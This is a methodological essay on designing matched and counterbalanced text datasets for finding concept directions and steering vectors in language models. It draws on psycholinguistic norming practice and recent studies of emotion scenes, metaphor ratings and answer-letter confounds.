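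Predictability is easier to measure for a model than for people. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log probabilities of the actual tokens add up to the log probability of the text. Suppose that after "a person is" the model gives "happy" a probability of 0.02 and "sad" 0.005. The surprisal, defined as −log₂ of the probability, is then 5.6 bits for "happy" and 7.6 bits for "sad". If the positive word is the more predictable one in every pair, the direction may partly represent predictability.

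Sometimes the events in a pair of texts can't be made equally unexpected without losing the concept. A father who finds his daughter's college fund empty is angry partly because he did not expect it. An author could instead add a third kind of text, in which an event is just as unexpected but upsets nobody, and check whether it scores like the angry texts.

Three further properties depend on how the researcher reads the activations:

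- **Position of the key word.** Only the positions from the key word onward can reflect it. In a ten-token text, a key word at position 3 can affect eight activations, and one at position 9 can affect two. If the researcher averages over the text, an early word has more influence.
- **Final token.** If the researcher reads only the last activation, that token's own identity contributes to it directly. Positive texts that end in exclamation marks and negative ones that end in periods would build this difference into the direction. A fixed ending, such as the "I feel:" that Tagliabue and colleagues used, makes the final token identical throughout.
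- **Punctuation.** Each dash, quotation mark or line break takes up its own position or changes a neighboring token, so the sets should agree in how many they contain and of which kinds.

### One template and one changed word

Building pairs from a template solves nearly all of these problems. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", which have the same subject, grammar and punctuation. Only the last word differs, and the researchers read the activation there.

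But sentences that differ in one word also differ in everything the model associates with that word. "Happy" and "sad" differ in frequency, in the words that usually appear near them and in how positive they are, as well as in the emotion they name. Using 100 subjects does not separate these differences, because every pair ends in the same two words. The direction is the average effect of exchanging one word for the other, so, as with "furious", the data cannot show whether it represents the emotion or the word.

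The experiment offers some evidence on this point because its models generate both text and images. The researchers added the text-derived directions to the model's activations while it was generating image tokens. At the middle layers of one model, UniAR, these directions had on average 84% of the effect of image-derived directions, so they must carry more than a tendency to write a particular word. But a model that draws pictures from written descriptions has to connect the word "happy" with smiling faces, so a representation of the word could steer images too.

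Transfer from images to text is more informative. The researchers derived directions from images by having an editing model make the person in a picture happier or sadder while keeping the pose and background the same. Steering text in UniAR with these directions had 74% of the effect of steering with text-derived ones. For many concepts, the text and image directions were also similar. Emotion transferred especially well, so its template probably captured something that a facial expression also conveys. Left versus right failed to transfer in most settings, even though its text pairs were built the same way. How closely two sentences match is therefore weak evidence of whether the direction extends beyond their words.

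None of this tests whether the happiness direction responds to a written scene in which someone is happy and no word says so.

### Scenes without the emotion word

Keeman takes the opposite approach and bans words for the emotion, so each scene has to convey it through what happens. In AIPsy-Affect, a scene about rage may not contain "furious", "livid" or any other close synonym, related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman wrote each scene under this rule, checked it against lists of emotion words, and rewrote it if the check found any.

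The 192 emotional scenes cover every combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, with four scenes for each. The emotions, taken from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme, are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The situations are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance, and witnessing something in public. Because each emotion occurs in each situation, a response to rage cannot be confused with a response to money, as it could if all the angry scenes were about theft. Keeman says that an earlier version with three situations made it harder to tell responses to emotions from responses to situations.

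The neutral versions keep the characters, setting and objects but change what happens. In the angry college-fund scene, the father has thrown the papers on the floor, and at the end he picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on a table, and at the end he checks an online portal and adds figures to a spreadsheet.

There are also 48 scenes of moderate intensity, which let a researcher check whether a score rises with the strength of the emotion. Another 48 texts, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass, are vivid but have no human drama. They address a possible confound in the main pairs. If the emotional scenes are more detailed than the neutral ones, a probe could succeed by detecting detail, but such a probe should also respond to these vivid texts.

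Keeman then ran three automatic text-analysis tools on the dataset, with 90 texts containing emotion words for comparison.

VADER, a sentiment tool, adds up positive and negative values for the words it recognizes and adjusts the total with a few rules. It scored the emotional scenes as significantly more negative than the neutral ones. Keeman looked up the 441 strongly positive or negative words responsible for this difference and found that none named an emotion. The most frequent included "hand", "block", "clean", "wrong" and "died". VADER's scores also often contradicted the intended emotion, with a median of −0.45 for amazement and slightly above zero for rage and grief.

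The second tool, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, links about 14,000 words to emotions. It matched 6.0% of the words in the emotional scenes and 7.1% in the neutral ones. Negative words were slightly more common in the emotional scenes (1.3% versus 0.9%).

The last was a small language model trained to classify Reddit comments by emotion. It gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.29 for the moderate scenes and 0.24 for the neutral ones. However, it chose the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of the comparison texts with emotion words. Guessing among its seven categories would give 14.3%. The model labeled most of the scenes as disgust, whatever emotion the author had intended.

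### How far the guarantee reaches

Keeman guarantees that no part of a model can use the presence of an emotion word to tell an emotional scene in the dataset from its neutral partner, and the checks support this. Keeman also makes the stronger claim that methods based on emotion words alone cannot recover the emotion, while a model that uses context can at least detect it. The reported figures suggest that this contrast is weaker than the claim implies.

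The comparisons use the Mann–Whitney test, which takes every combination of one text from each set and counts how often the first has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Dividing the count by the number of combinations gives an AUROC. With 192 texts in each set, there are 36,864 combinations. For VADER, a general word list that nobody had adjusted to these texts, the count is 11,500.5, or 31%. The emotional scene therefore has the lower, more negative score in the other 69%, which is an AUROC of 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.73 for the trained language model. Vocabulary alone thus separates the two sets almost as well as the model that was supposed to show that the emotion is in the situation.

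This does not contradict the guarantee, because "died" and "wrong" are not names of emotions. But a direction built from the pairs would contain whatever the model represents about words like these, in proportion to how much more often they occur in the emotional scenes. The mismatch with the intended emotions shows that VADER cannot distinguish amazement from grief, but it does not remove this problem. Words for trouble can still separate emotional scenes from neutral ones because they are more common in the emotional scenes, including some of the pleasant ones.

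The lathe texts partly control for sentiment words. VADER separates them from the neutral scenes about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.68, because its list includes words such as "error" and "block". A probe that relied on those words should respond to the lathe texts too. The lathe texts control less well for words such as "died", which rarely appear in descriptions of machinery.

Sassenhagen and Alday's objection applies to some of the claims about the second tool. Keeman found no significant difference between the eight emotions in six of the NRC lexicon's eight categories, and concludes that the lexicon cannot distinguish the emotions. But with 24 scenes per emotion, the tests could easily miss a moderate difference. The average rate of each word category for each emotion, or the accuracy of a classifier using those rates, would be more informative than a p-value.

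Pairs matched on characters and word count can still differ in style. The two college-fund scenes are almost equally long, but the angry one has eight sentences and the neutral one has six. This is partly because of the endings, where the angry father's hesitation takes three short sentences and the neutral father's bookkeeping takes one long one. One pair is not enough to tell whether the author does this habitually. If so, the direction for emotion will also include short sentences and extra periods. A single author's habits could run through the whole set, and Keeman plans a version written by several clinicians.

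The paper notes possible confounds in two groups of its scenes. Scenes of loathing often use dehumanizing language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which may be associated with disgust without naming it. Scenes of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their neutral partners.

The paper reports no ratings by readers, so there is no independent evidence that people find the scenes angry or sad, or the neutral versions neutral. The classifier's 5.2% could mean that it depends on emotion words, as Keeman concludes, or that some scenes do not clearly convey the intended emotion. Asking readers to choose an emotion for each scene could settle this.

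The paper also doesn't report a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, trained on the scenes themselves. VADER and the NRC lexicon use fixed word lists, so they miss any other word that is more common in one version of the scenes. A fair test would train the classifier on five of the six situations and test it on the sixth, keeping the two versions of each scene together. Barenholtz's results with averaged word vectors suggest that such a classifier could do considerably better than 0.69. A model's probe would then need to beat the classifier's score. Probes on six models reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the first 9 to 38% of the layers on Keeman's earlier set of 96 scenes, which was too small for finer comparisons. Without a word-based score for comparison, it is hard to say how much of that perfect result depended on the model understanding the scenes.

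For some concepts, an author can keep the vocabulary constant by rearranging the words, much as Stowe and Kaan did with their comma. "The surgeon said that the operation had failed, not the machine" is bad news, and swapping "operation" and "machine" makes it a relief. A classifier that only counts words cannot tell the two sentences apart. They still end in different words, so a researcher who uses the activation at the last token would have to add the same closing phrase to both. Few situations change from bad to good when two nouns are swapped, so a set made only of such sentences would represent a narrow kind of bad news.

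## Norming candidate items and choosing which to keep

Researchers need readers' judgments to establish whether a scene conveys anger, or whether it is more vivid than its neutral version. They ask independent readers to judge more candidate items than they need, then use the average and spread of the answers to discard items by a rule set in advance. Without such a rule, researchers may unintentionally discard the items that would have weakened the result.

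### Completions and ratings

In a completion task, or cloze task, readers see an unfinished text and write what they think comes next. The cloze probability of a word is the share of readers who supply it. If 17 of 20 readers complete "When he saw the empty account, the father felt" with "angry", the cloze probability of "angry" is 0.85. Psycholinguists mostly use this to measure how predictable a word is, which surprisal already measures for a language model. Completions are still a good way to check that a text conveys the intended emotion, because readers name the emotion without a hint. The dataset's author has to decide beforehand whether "furious" and "betrayed" count as anger.

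In a rating task, readers score each item on a property, often from 1 to 7. This works for properties that nobody would mention in a completion, such as formality, but the question can suggest an answer. A reader who has to say how angry a character is may find anger they would otherwise have missed.

The question put to raters also has to be precise. *How Familiar is 'Familiarity'?* (Buchanan, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 60 norming studies of words. Its preliminary analysis found that researchers often confuse familiarity with subjective frequency, which is how often people think they have encountered a word. Some researchers also did not report how they cleaned their data.

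In *Metaphors in context and in isolation*, Pissani and de Almeida (2026) collected ratings of 300 two-word metaphors, such as "broken heart", from 164 people, each of whom judged only one property. The instructions defined the property and gave examples. For concreteness, they explained that "zebra" in "zebra crossing" conveys stripes, which people can see, and so should be rated 6 or 7, while "bomb" in "truth bomb" conveys bluntness and should be rated 2 or 3. Some trials told people which number to press, to check their attention. The researchers excluded another 34 people, about one in six of those who started. Twelve did not finish, 11 did not use the full scale, nine failed an attention check, and two had already taken part in another version.

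The intraclass correlation measures agreement by comparing the differences between items with the disagreement among raters. A value near 1 means that another group of raters would produce nearly the same averages. In one study, it was 0.94 for ratings of how metaphorical an expression is, but 0.70 for ratings of aptness (how well the metaphor fits what it describes) when expressions were shown without a sentence, with about 25 raters each. A vague property therefore needs more raters than a clear one to get equally stable averages.

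### From 320 candidates to 200

In *An Electrophysiological Abstractness Effect for Metaphorical Meaning Making*, Forgács (2020) wrote 320 French pairs to compare brain responses to new metaphors and new literal expressions. Each pair combined one adjective with two nouns, as in "tasty dependence" and "tasty plum". French adjectives usually follow the noun, so he could record the response to the same final word in both conditions.

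Forgács had 103 readers, none of whom took part in the main experiment, rate the expressions from 1 to 7 for meaningfulness, concreteness and literalness. He asked how literal each expression was so that he wouldn't have to explain what "metaphorical" means. He kept a pair only if the metaphor scored lower than its partner on both concreteness and literalness.

Readers found the metaphor more concrete than the literal expression in 41 pairs, and found the metaphor more literal in another 62. Their judgments contradicted the author's intention in nearly a third of the pairs, even though he had taken care to avoid metaphors with a possible literal reading. He kept the 200 pairs with the highest meaningfulness from the remaining 217, all at least 2.5.

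A second group of 63 readers then rated these 200 pairs on further properties. They found the literal expressions easier to imagine than the metaphors, with average ratings of 5.28 and 4.06. The literal expressions were also more meaningful, at 5.39 against 4.04, because the rule had set a minimum for meaningfulness without requiring the two versions to match. These gaps are not much smaller than the intended gap in literalness, 5.11 against 3.37.

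Forgács dealt with this in the analysis by adding the ratings to his statistical models one at a time. He found that the response to metaphors depended on how abstract they were, not on how imaginable or meaningful. A plain difference in means doesn't adjust for these ratings, so a direction built from these pairs would also reflect imageability and meaningfulness. If the second group had rated all 320 pairs before the selection, he could have looked for a subset with smaller gaps.

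### Norming concept pairs

Suppose an author wants a direction for anger and writes each situation twice, once with an angry character and once with a sad one. The second character is sad rather than neutral because a neutral version would nearly always be more pleasant than the angry one, so the two would rarely match on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a text is). Each reader sees only one version of a pair, without its label. One group rates how angry the character is, and other groups rate valence, formality and vividness, which could easily change along with anger.

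Before looking at the ratings, the author sets three conditions for keeping a pair. The angry text must score at least 2 points higher for anger. The standard deviation of the anger ratings must be at most 1.5 for each text. The other three properties must each differ by no more than 1 point. The table shows invented averages from 20 readers per text and scale, with the angry version first.

| Situation | Anger | Valence | Formality | Vividness | Result |
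|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builder keeps the deposit | 6.2 / 2.4 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 3.5 / 3.4 | 4.6 / 4.3 | Keep |
| A flight leaves early | 5.9 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 4.8 | 4.4 / 4.1 | Drop: formality differs |
| A friend forgets a birthday | 3.6 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.9 / 3.8 | Drop: too little anger |
| A sister sells the piano | 4.5 / 2.1 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 3.2 | 4.2 / 4.4 | Drop: readers disagree |

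The flight pair differs clearly in anger, but the angry traveler swears at the gate while the sad one writes politely to the airline. With many pairs like this, the direction would also include informal language. The piano pair looks acceptable apart from the wide spread in its ratings. Ten readers gave the angry version a 7 and ten gave it a 2, for a standard deviation of about 2.6. Perhaps half of them assumed that the sister had the right to sell the piano.

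A tolerance of 1 point allows for noise in the ratings. If the ratings of each text have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two averages, each from 20 readers, has a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/20), or 0.38 points. With a tolerance of half a point, a perfectly matched pair would fail on any one property about 19% of the time, and on at least one of the three about 46% of the time. With a tolerance of 1 point, it would fail on at least one about 3% of the time.

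The average gap over the whole set needs its own check, as it does for length, and the author can be stricter about it. Over 100 pairs, rating noise adds a standard error of only 0.04 points to this average, so an average gap of 0.3 points in vividness would be a real confound. The author can reduce it by replacing some of the pairs that have the largest gaps.

The ratings of the surviving pairs will look slightly too good, because some pairs passed by luck. New readers would probably find a somewhat smaller difference in anger and somewhat larger differences in the other properties. Norming the final set again with new readers gives less biased ratings. Both versions should go to readers recruited in the same way, since the article *Stimulus norming* notes important differences between ratings collected online and in person.

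### Can language models replace the raters?

Norming 200 pairs on four properties with 20 readers per text takes 32,000 judgments. A language model could supply ratings in minutes. Two recent studies of metaphors tested how well such ratings agree with people's.

In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026) gave the 300 metaphors to eight open-weight language models, running each model three times per item and averaging its answers. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations with human ratings among the eight models, for all 300 metaphors and for 24 used in an earlier experiment. Constituency refers to which of the two words carries the metaphor.

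| Property | All 300 metaphors | Subset of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (in a sentence) | 0.58 to 0.77 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Metaphoricity | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.72 |
| Concreteness | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Aptness (in a sentence) | 0.24 to 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.29 |
| Constituency | 0.05 to 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.80 |

The models agreed with people most consistently on familiarity, which the human study had defined as how much people had heard or read an expression before. The huge amount of text a model is trained on contains good information about that. Agreement on aptness was weak, and disagreement among the human raters explains little of this weakness, since their reliability of 0.78 would still allow a correlation of nearly 0.9.

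Pissani and colleagues suggest that models do well when a rating depends on which words occur together, and badly when it requires working out how the two words relate. The constituency results do not fit this explanation well. Five models scored 0.69 or more, and all five were built to reason step by step before answering. The three that answer directly scored 0.05, 0.07 and 0.45. The weakness may therefore come partly from answering without reasoning first, and newer reasoning models could do better.

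Repeating a prompt tests whether a model's ratings are stable, but not whether they are accurate. On constituency, Mistral Small's three runs agreed well with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, but its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.07.

The models' ratings were less useful as replacements for human ones. In the earlier experiment, people read each of the 24 metaphors in a sentence and then chose the next word. When the wrong option related to the metaphor's literal meaning, people were slower if the metaphor was more concrete. This effect did not appear when any of the eight models' concreteness ratings replaced the human ones.

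Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, reached a more favorable conclusion after testing three older OpenAI models on 687 Italian and English metaphors. The models' ratings agreed moderately to strongly with human ratings on familiarity, and most strongly on comprehensibility. They also predicted people's response times and brain activity about as well as human ratings did. The researchers conclude that the larger models can replace or supplement human raters, but they too found weaker agreement for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or movement.

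The comprehensibility result probably overstates how well the models distinguish one metaphor from another. Only 48 of the 144 items were metaphors, and the rest were literal or nonsensical sentences. A model could get a high correlation just by telling these three kinds apart. Both teams also note that some of the human ratings may have been in the models' training data.

Mangiaterra and colleagues used a method that gives finer ratings without repeated runs. They took the three most likely answers and weighted each by its probability. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave probabilities of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to a 3 and 0.037 to a 1, so the combined rating was

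2 × 0.768 + 3 × 0.195 + 1 × 0.037 = 2.158

Neither study tested formality or the vividness of whole scenes. According to Pissani and colleagues, earlier work by Trott found correlations above 0.80 between GPT-4 and people for the valence, concreteness and arousal of single words, but a scene can be unpleasant without containing an unpleasant word. An author who wants to use a model should therefore first have people rate a sample of the texts on each property. The sample cannot be very small. If the true correlation between the model's ratings and people's is 0.6, 24 texts could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.26 to 0.81, whereas 100 texts would narrow the range to about 0.46 to 0.71.

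To check matching, the author should also compare the gap between the two versions in people's ratings with the gap in the model's ratings, because the correlation can miss errors that affect only one version. A model that rates every text one point too vivid leaves the gap within each pair unchanged, but one that underrates vividness only in angry texts could hide a real gap, even if its ratings correlate with people's at 0.8.

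### When the model under study also rates

Using the model under study as a rater can also bias later tests of that model. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate how angry each of 500 scenes is, keeps the scenes it rates correctly, and then shows that a probe on the same model's activations separates the angry scenes from the others. The filtering removed most of the scenes in which the model failed to recognize anger, so the probe's score overestimates how well the model recognizes anger in general.

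The model's mistakes also enter the dataset. If it treats exclamation marks as a sign of anger, its ratings will favor angry scenes with exclamation marks and neutral scenes without them. This selection introduces a punctuation confound that the original candidates may not have had, and the model's own ratings cannot reveal it. Stories written by the model under study, such as those in Sofroniew and colleagues, carry a similar risk because the model writes each emotion as it already represents it.

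Using a different model as the rater helps with the first problem, since it will not miss anger in exactly the same scenes. It helps less with the second, because models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. Human ratings of a random sample, including scenes the model rejected, show how many good items the model discarded and how many bad ones it kept.

The model under study is the right judge only of facts about itself, such as how predictable it finds a word.

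### Choosing items with the result in view

Human authors can also bias a selection, even when every item passes the matching rules. Forster (2000), in *The Potential for Experimenter Bias Effects in Word Recognition Experiments*, gave experimenters pairs of words matched for frequency and asked them which word people would recognize faster. The experimenters answered correctly more often than chance. An experimenter who picks words by hand can therefore unintentionally favor a hypothesis before collecting any data.

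Liben-Nowell and colleagues showed how much selecting items could achieve when the results were already known. They used 1,081 one-syllable words that listeners had tried to identify over the noise of six people talking. About 30 people had heard each word, so the researchers knew what share had recognized it.

One property they examined was the clustering coefficient. A word's competitors are the words that differ from it by one sound, such as "bar", "core" and "call" for "car". The coefficient is the share of pairs of competitors that also differ from each other by one sound. If "car" had six competitors, they would form 15 pairs. If the two words differed by one sound in three of those pairs, the coefficient would be 3/15, or 0.2. Earlier studies had compared matched sets of words and concluded that a high coefficient makes a word harder to recognize.

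The researchers had a computer choose 50 words with low coefficients and 50 with high ones, matched to within 0.05 standard deviations on average frequency and average number of competitors. Among the selections that met this rule, the program searched for the one in which the high words did best compared with the low words, and the one in which they did worst. It found a large effect in each direction. Both selections would have passed as carefully matched experiments, yet they support opposite conclusions.

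The program needed the recognition scores to find these extremes, but an experimenter normally doesn't have them when choosing words. Liben-Nowell and colleagues therefore also drew 5,000 matched selections for each property at random, without using the scores. Common words were significantly easier to recognize in 72.6% of the selections, and words with many competitors were significantly harder in 53.8%. The clustering coefficient, which had no significant effect in the full list of words, had one in only 2.1% of the selections (64 favored high coefficients and 41 favored low ones). Random matched selections rarely produced a false effect, but they missed the real effect of frequency more than a quarter of the time.

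Researchers who study language models are much closer than psycholinguists to having full knowledge of how their candidate items behave. A psycholinguist has to recruit listeners to learn how people respond to a word, but an interpretability researcher can run a model on every candidate text in minutes. Nothing stops them from testing a direction, rewriting the pairs on which it failed, and testing again.

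Suppose a direction is unrelated to the concept. By chance, it will give the positive text the higher score in about 100 of 200 pairs. If the researcher drops the other 100 as unclear examples, the direction succeeds on every remaining pair, but it would still succeed on only about half of new pairs. Dropping pairs this way would also inflate the success rate of a real but weak direction, and nothing in the final dataset would show that this had happened.

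Discarding pairs because readers disagree about them does not cause this problem, as long as the researcher applies the rule without looking at the model's results. The researcher can also use those results to choose the pairs that define a direction, as long as they test the direction on texts selected without using the results.

### A filter that uses the model's activations

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) automatically generates and filters pairs of prompts. It uses them to build directions that steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Both prompts in a pair ask the model to guess a word from clues. The clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account", and those for "treasury" might be "money, finance, bonds, reserve". For each pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists, and four filters reduce them to about 130.

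The first filter applies fixed rules to the wording. It drops a pair if a clue gives the answer away, if a clue is as general as "thing" or "place", or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second filter, GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the clues fit the right word and whether the lists are similar in style. It answers the full set three times, and the filter keeps a pair only if every answer is favorable. The last filter removes near-duplicates.

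Only the third filter depends on the model under study. It trains a probe on 80% of the lists to tell positive lists from negative ones by their activations at the final token, then tests the probe on the other 20%. The filter removes pairs with an AUROC below 0.70, but an AUROC describes a group of lists, and the paper does not explain how it is used to remove individual pairs.

This filter biases any claim about how well the model separates the two words, because it keeps only lists that the model already separates. A researcher therefore couldn't use the surviving lists as evidence that "bank" and "treasury" have distinct representations. The filter also makes different words harder to compare. Abstract words such as "luck" and "ambiguity" generally had lower AUROC values than concrete ones such as "clinic", so their surviving lists may be less typical of the full set. Lists can also pass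 because of differences unrelated to meaning. If GPT-4o gave the "bank" lists shorter words, for example, they would be more likely to pass, and only the question about style might catch the problem.

Claims about steering are better supported, because the steering tests don't use the clue lists, so the filter only selects training data. The researchers steered the model while it completed sentences such as "The government moved public reserves to the", and GPT-4o scored the shift toward the target word from 0 to 2. On sentences that suggest the target word, the Llama model's average score was 1.28 with all four filters and 0.84 without the separability filter. On sentences that suggest the related word, the scores were 0.66 and 0.44. If the filter had mainly selected for some quirk of the clue lists, it should not have improved steering on ordinary sentences.

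However, the researchers also filtered the test sentences, keeping only those that a language model completed with the intended word in at least three of five attempts. In the first kind of sentence, the intended word is already the target, so a high score is weak evidence that the direction can replace one word with another. The score of 0.66 is more informative, but it applies to sentences with fairly predictable endings, and steering might work better or worse where many endings are possible.

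GPT-4o also wrote the clue lists, checked them, wrote the test sentences and judged the results. The steered models were Llama and Qwen, so no model rated itself. But if GPT-4o distinguished "guilt" from "shame" in an unusual way, the lists, the sentences and the scores could all reflect it. Three people labeled 200 of the results, and GPT-4o's verdict of success or failure matched the majority on 87% of them. Agreement was lowest for abstract words.

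A researcher who wants to use a separability filter like this and also measure separability can first set aside, say, 100 random pairs that have passed the checks on wording and meaning. The researcher can then filter the remaining pairs and build the direction from those that pass. The AUROC on the 100 reserved pairs, including any the filter would have dropped, estimates how well the direction separates the concept in the texts the author set out to write.

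## Counterbalancing answers, contexts and templates

Matching cannot remove every difference between two conditions. In a two-choice question, either the concept answer or its alternative has to be option A, and when people in an experiment read both kinds of sentence, one kind has to come first. Researchers can only divide such properties equally between the conditions, so that they change both averages by the same amount.

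### A Latin square with four items

Stowe and Kaan give four sentences that work with or without a comma, such as "The lady noticed the stains and the rug was rather smelly". Without a comma before "and", readers may at first think that the lady also noticed the rug. To measure how much this misreading slows them down at "was", a researcher writes both versions of each sentence and divides the readers into two groups.

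| Item | Group 1 reads | Group 2 reads |
|---|---|---|
| The hairdresser and the scissors | No comma | Comma |
| The painter and the walls | Comma | No comma |
| The lady and the stains | No comma | Comma |
| The janitor and the mop | Comma | No comma |

Each participant reads four sentences, two with a comma and two without. Suppose that readers in group 1 take 400 milliseconds to read "was" in the hairdresser sentence with a comma, and that leaving out the comma adds 40 milliseconds. With or without the comma, "was" takes 30 milliseconds longer in the painter sentence than in the hairdresser sentence, 10 longer in the lady sentence and 60 longer in the janitor sentence. Readers in group 2 take 50 milliseconds longer than those in group 1 to read "was" in every sentence.

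Group 1 averages 445 milliseconds both with and without the comma, because its two sentences with commas are the harder ones. Group 2 averages 535 without the comma and 455 with it. Neither group alone shows the true effect of 40 milliseconds, but the averages over both groups do: 490 without the comma and 450 with it. Every item and every group contributes equally to both averages, so the difficulty of the janitor sentence and the slowness of group 2 cancel out.

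The average is right, but the effect is harder to detect when results vary this much between groups. Stowe and Kaan therefore advise matching the sets of items that appear together in one condition. If the hairdresser and janitor sentences always appeared in the same condition, the two groups would show differences of 50 and 30 milliseconds instead of 0 and 80.

### Fillers and the order of sentences

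Fillers can hide the purpose of an experiment, and those with only one acceptable answer, such as a choice between "ten girl" and "ten girls", also show whether a participant is paying attention. The sentences of an unrelated experiment can serve as fillers.

Badly chosen fillers can weaken the effect under study. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is hard to read because people first take "raced" as the main verb. Stowe and Kaan warn that fillers such as "The letter written to Mary disappeared" remind readers of the same construction. This makes the horse sentence easier to read and shrinks the difference between it and a clearer version.

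They recommend randomizing the order only partly, because a completely random order could put several similar sentences in a row. In their example, each participant reads 16 experimental sentences in four conditions, along with 32 fillers. The researcher makes four blocks, each with one sentence from every condition and eight fillers, and shuffles the sentences within each block. The order of the blocks also varies between participants.

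### Which of these practices a model needs

If a frozen model processes each text as a separate prompt, researchers don't need to guard against memory, fatigue or guessing, but they still need to balance the texts.

| Practice | Reason with human readers | Separate prompts to a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant lists | Readers remember the other version | Unnecessary |
| Fillers | Readers notice the pattern | Unnecessary |
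| Practice items | Readers have to learn the task | Unnecessary |
| Varied order | Readers tire, learn and get bored | Unnecessary |
| Balancing answer letters and positions | Answers differ in more than content | Still needed |
| Balancing names, topics and templates | Texts differ in more than the concept | Still needed |

If people could read both versions of an item without the first reading affecting the second, as a frozen model can, each of the four comma items would show the 40-millisecond difference on its own.

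When several examples share one prompt, their order also needs balancing. If the positive text always comes first, the direction includes the effect of coming first. With one positive and one negative text per prompt, the researcher can run both orders. Five examples have 120 possible orders, but the researcher can put each example in each position once with only five prompts, by moving the last example to the front each time. This rotation keeps most examples next to the same neighbors, so a random selection of orders is better if neighbors might matter.

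The answers to the examples need balancing too. In a prompt with five solved two-choice questions, at least three answers will always share the same letter. The researcher can make A the more common letter in half of the prompts and B in the other half.

### How much "A minus B" enters the direction

Many datasets use two-choice questions because the concept answer is easy to mark. The positive text is the question followed by the letter of the concept answer, and the negative text is the same question followed by the other letter. The researcher reads the activation at that final letter. Let a be what the letter A contributes to the activation, and b what the letter B contributes.

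If the concept answer is A in 80% of the pairs, the positive texts contain 0.8a + 0.2b on average and the negative texts contain 0.2a + 0.8b. The difference in means therefore includes

(0.8a + 0.2b) − (0.2a + 0.8b) = 0.6(a − b)

If the concept answer is A in a fraction p of the pairs, the term is (2p − 1)(a − b), which is zero when p is 0.5. Because the researcher reads the activation at the letter, a − b can be large. The table assumes that a − b has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to the concept's direction, and that the concept's contribution is 3.

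| Share of pairs with the concept answer at A | Length of the letter term | Cosine between d and the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 6 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

Placing the concept answer at A in exactly 50 of 100 pairs, and at B in the other 50, removes the letter term. Choosing the letter by coin flip balances the two only on average. The number of concept answers at A then has a standard deviation of 5, and a count of 55 would leave a letter term of length 1.

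Even when the answer letters are split exactly evenly, they can still correlate with topic. Suppose the concept answer is A in every medical question and B in every legal one, with equal numbers of each. Letters and topics both balance overall, but "A in a medical question" occurs only in positive texts. If the model represents that combination separately, it becomes part of the concept direction. Running every question with the options in both orders prevents this. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does so for 300 questions from each dataset, pairing the letters by the meaning of their options and averaging over the two orders.

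An activation read before the answer letter appears can still depend on that letter. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions. It groups activations from the question text by the predicted position of the correct answer, then subtracts one position's average from another's. Adding this difference to activations moves them toward those for the chosen position, so answer position has its own usable direction while the model is still writing the question.

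### What balancing did not fix

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 two-choice datasets about traits such as narcissism and openness. They balanced the letters so that the concept answer was A as often as B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those too, so that the concept answer was equally often A and Yes, A and No, B and Yes, and B and No.

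For each test question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the model's preference for the concept answer as the difference between the two letters' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The slope of this preference against steering strength measures how well the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means that increasing the strength lowers the preference for the concept answer.

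The slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Part of this variation depended on the answer format. Steering generally worked better when the concept answer was "Yes". It worked better when that answer was B in one dataset and A in another, and neither letter was consistently better overall. These two properties explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

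A steering vector that also shifts preference toward one answer letter can look better on average than it is on individual questions. Suppose steering adds 1 unit of preference for the concept answer and 1.5 units for A. The slope is then 2.5 when the concept answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. If each case makes up half of the questions, the average slope is 1, even though steering lowers the preference for the concept answer whenever that answer is B.

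Balanced extraction data could not prevent this. Balancing keeps the average difference between the letters out of d, but the model can still respond to d differently when the options swap positions. This is an interaction, so a researcher has to test for it by reporting results separately for each letter and position.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem on 36 datasets of this kind. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was less reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in different directions, and when the positive and negative activations overlapped along d. A researcher can check the training data for both before steering.

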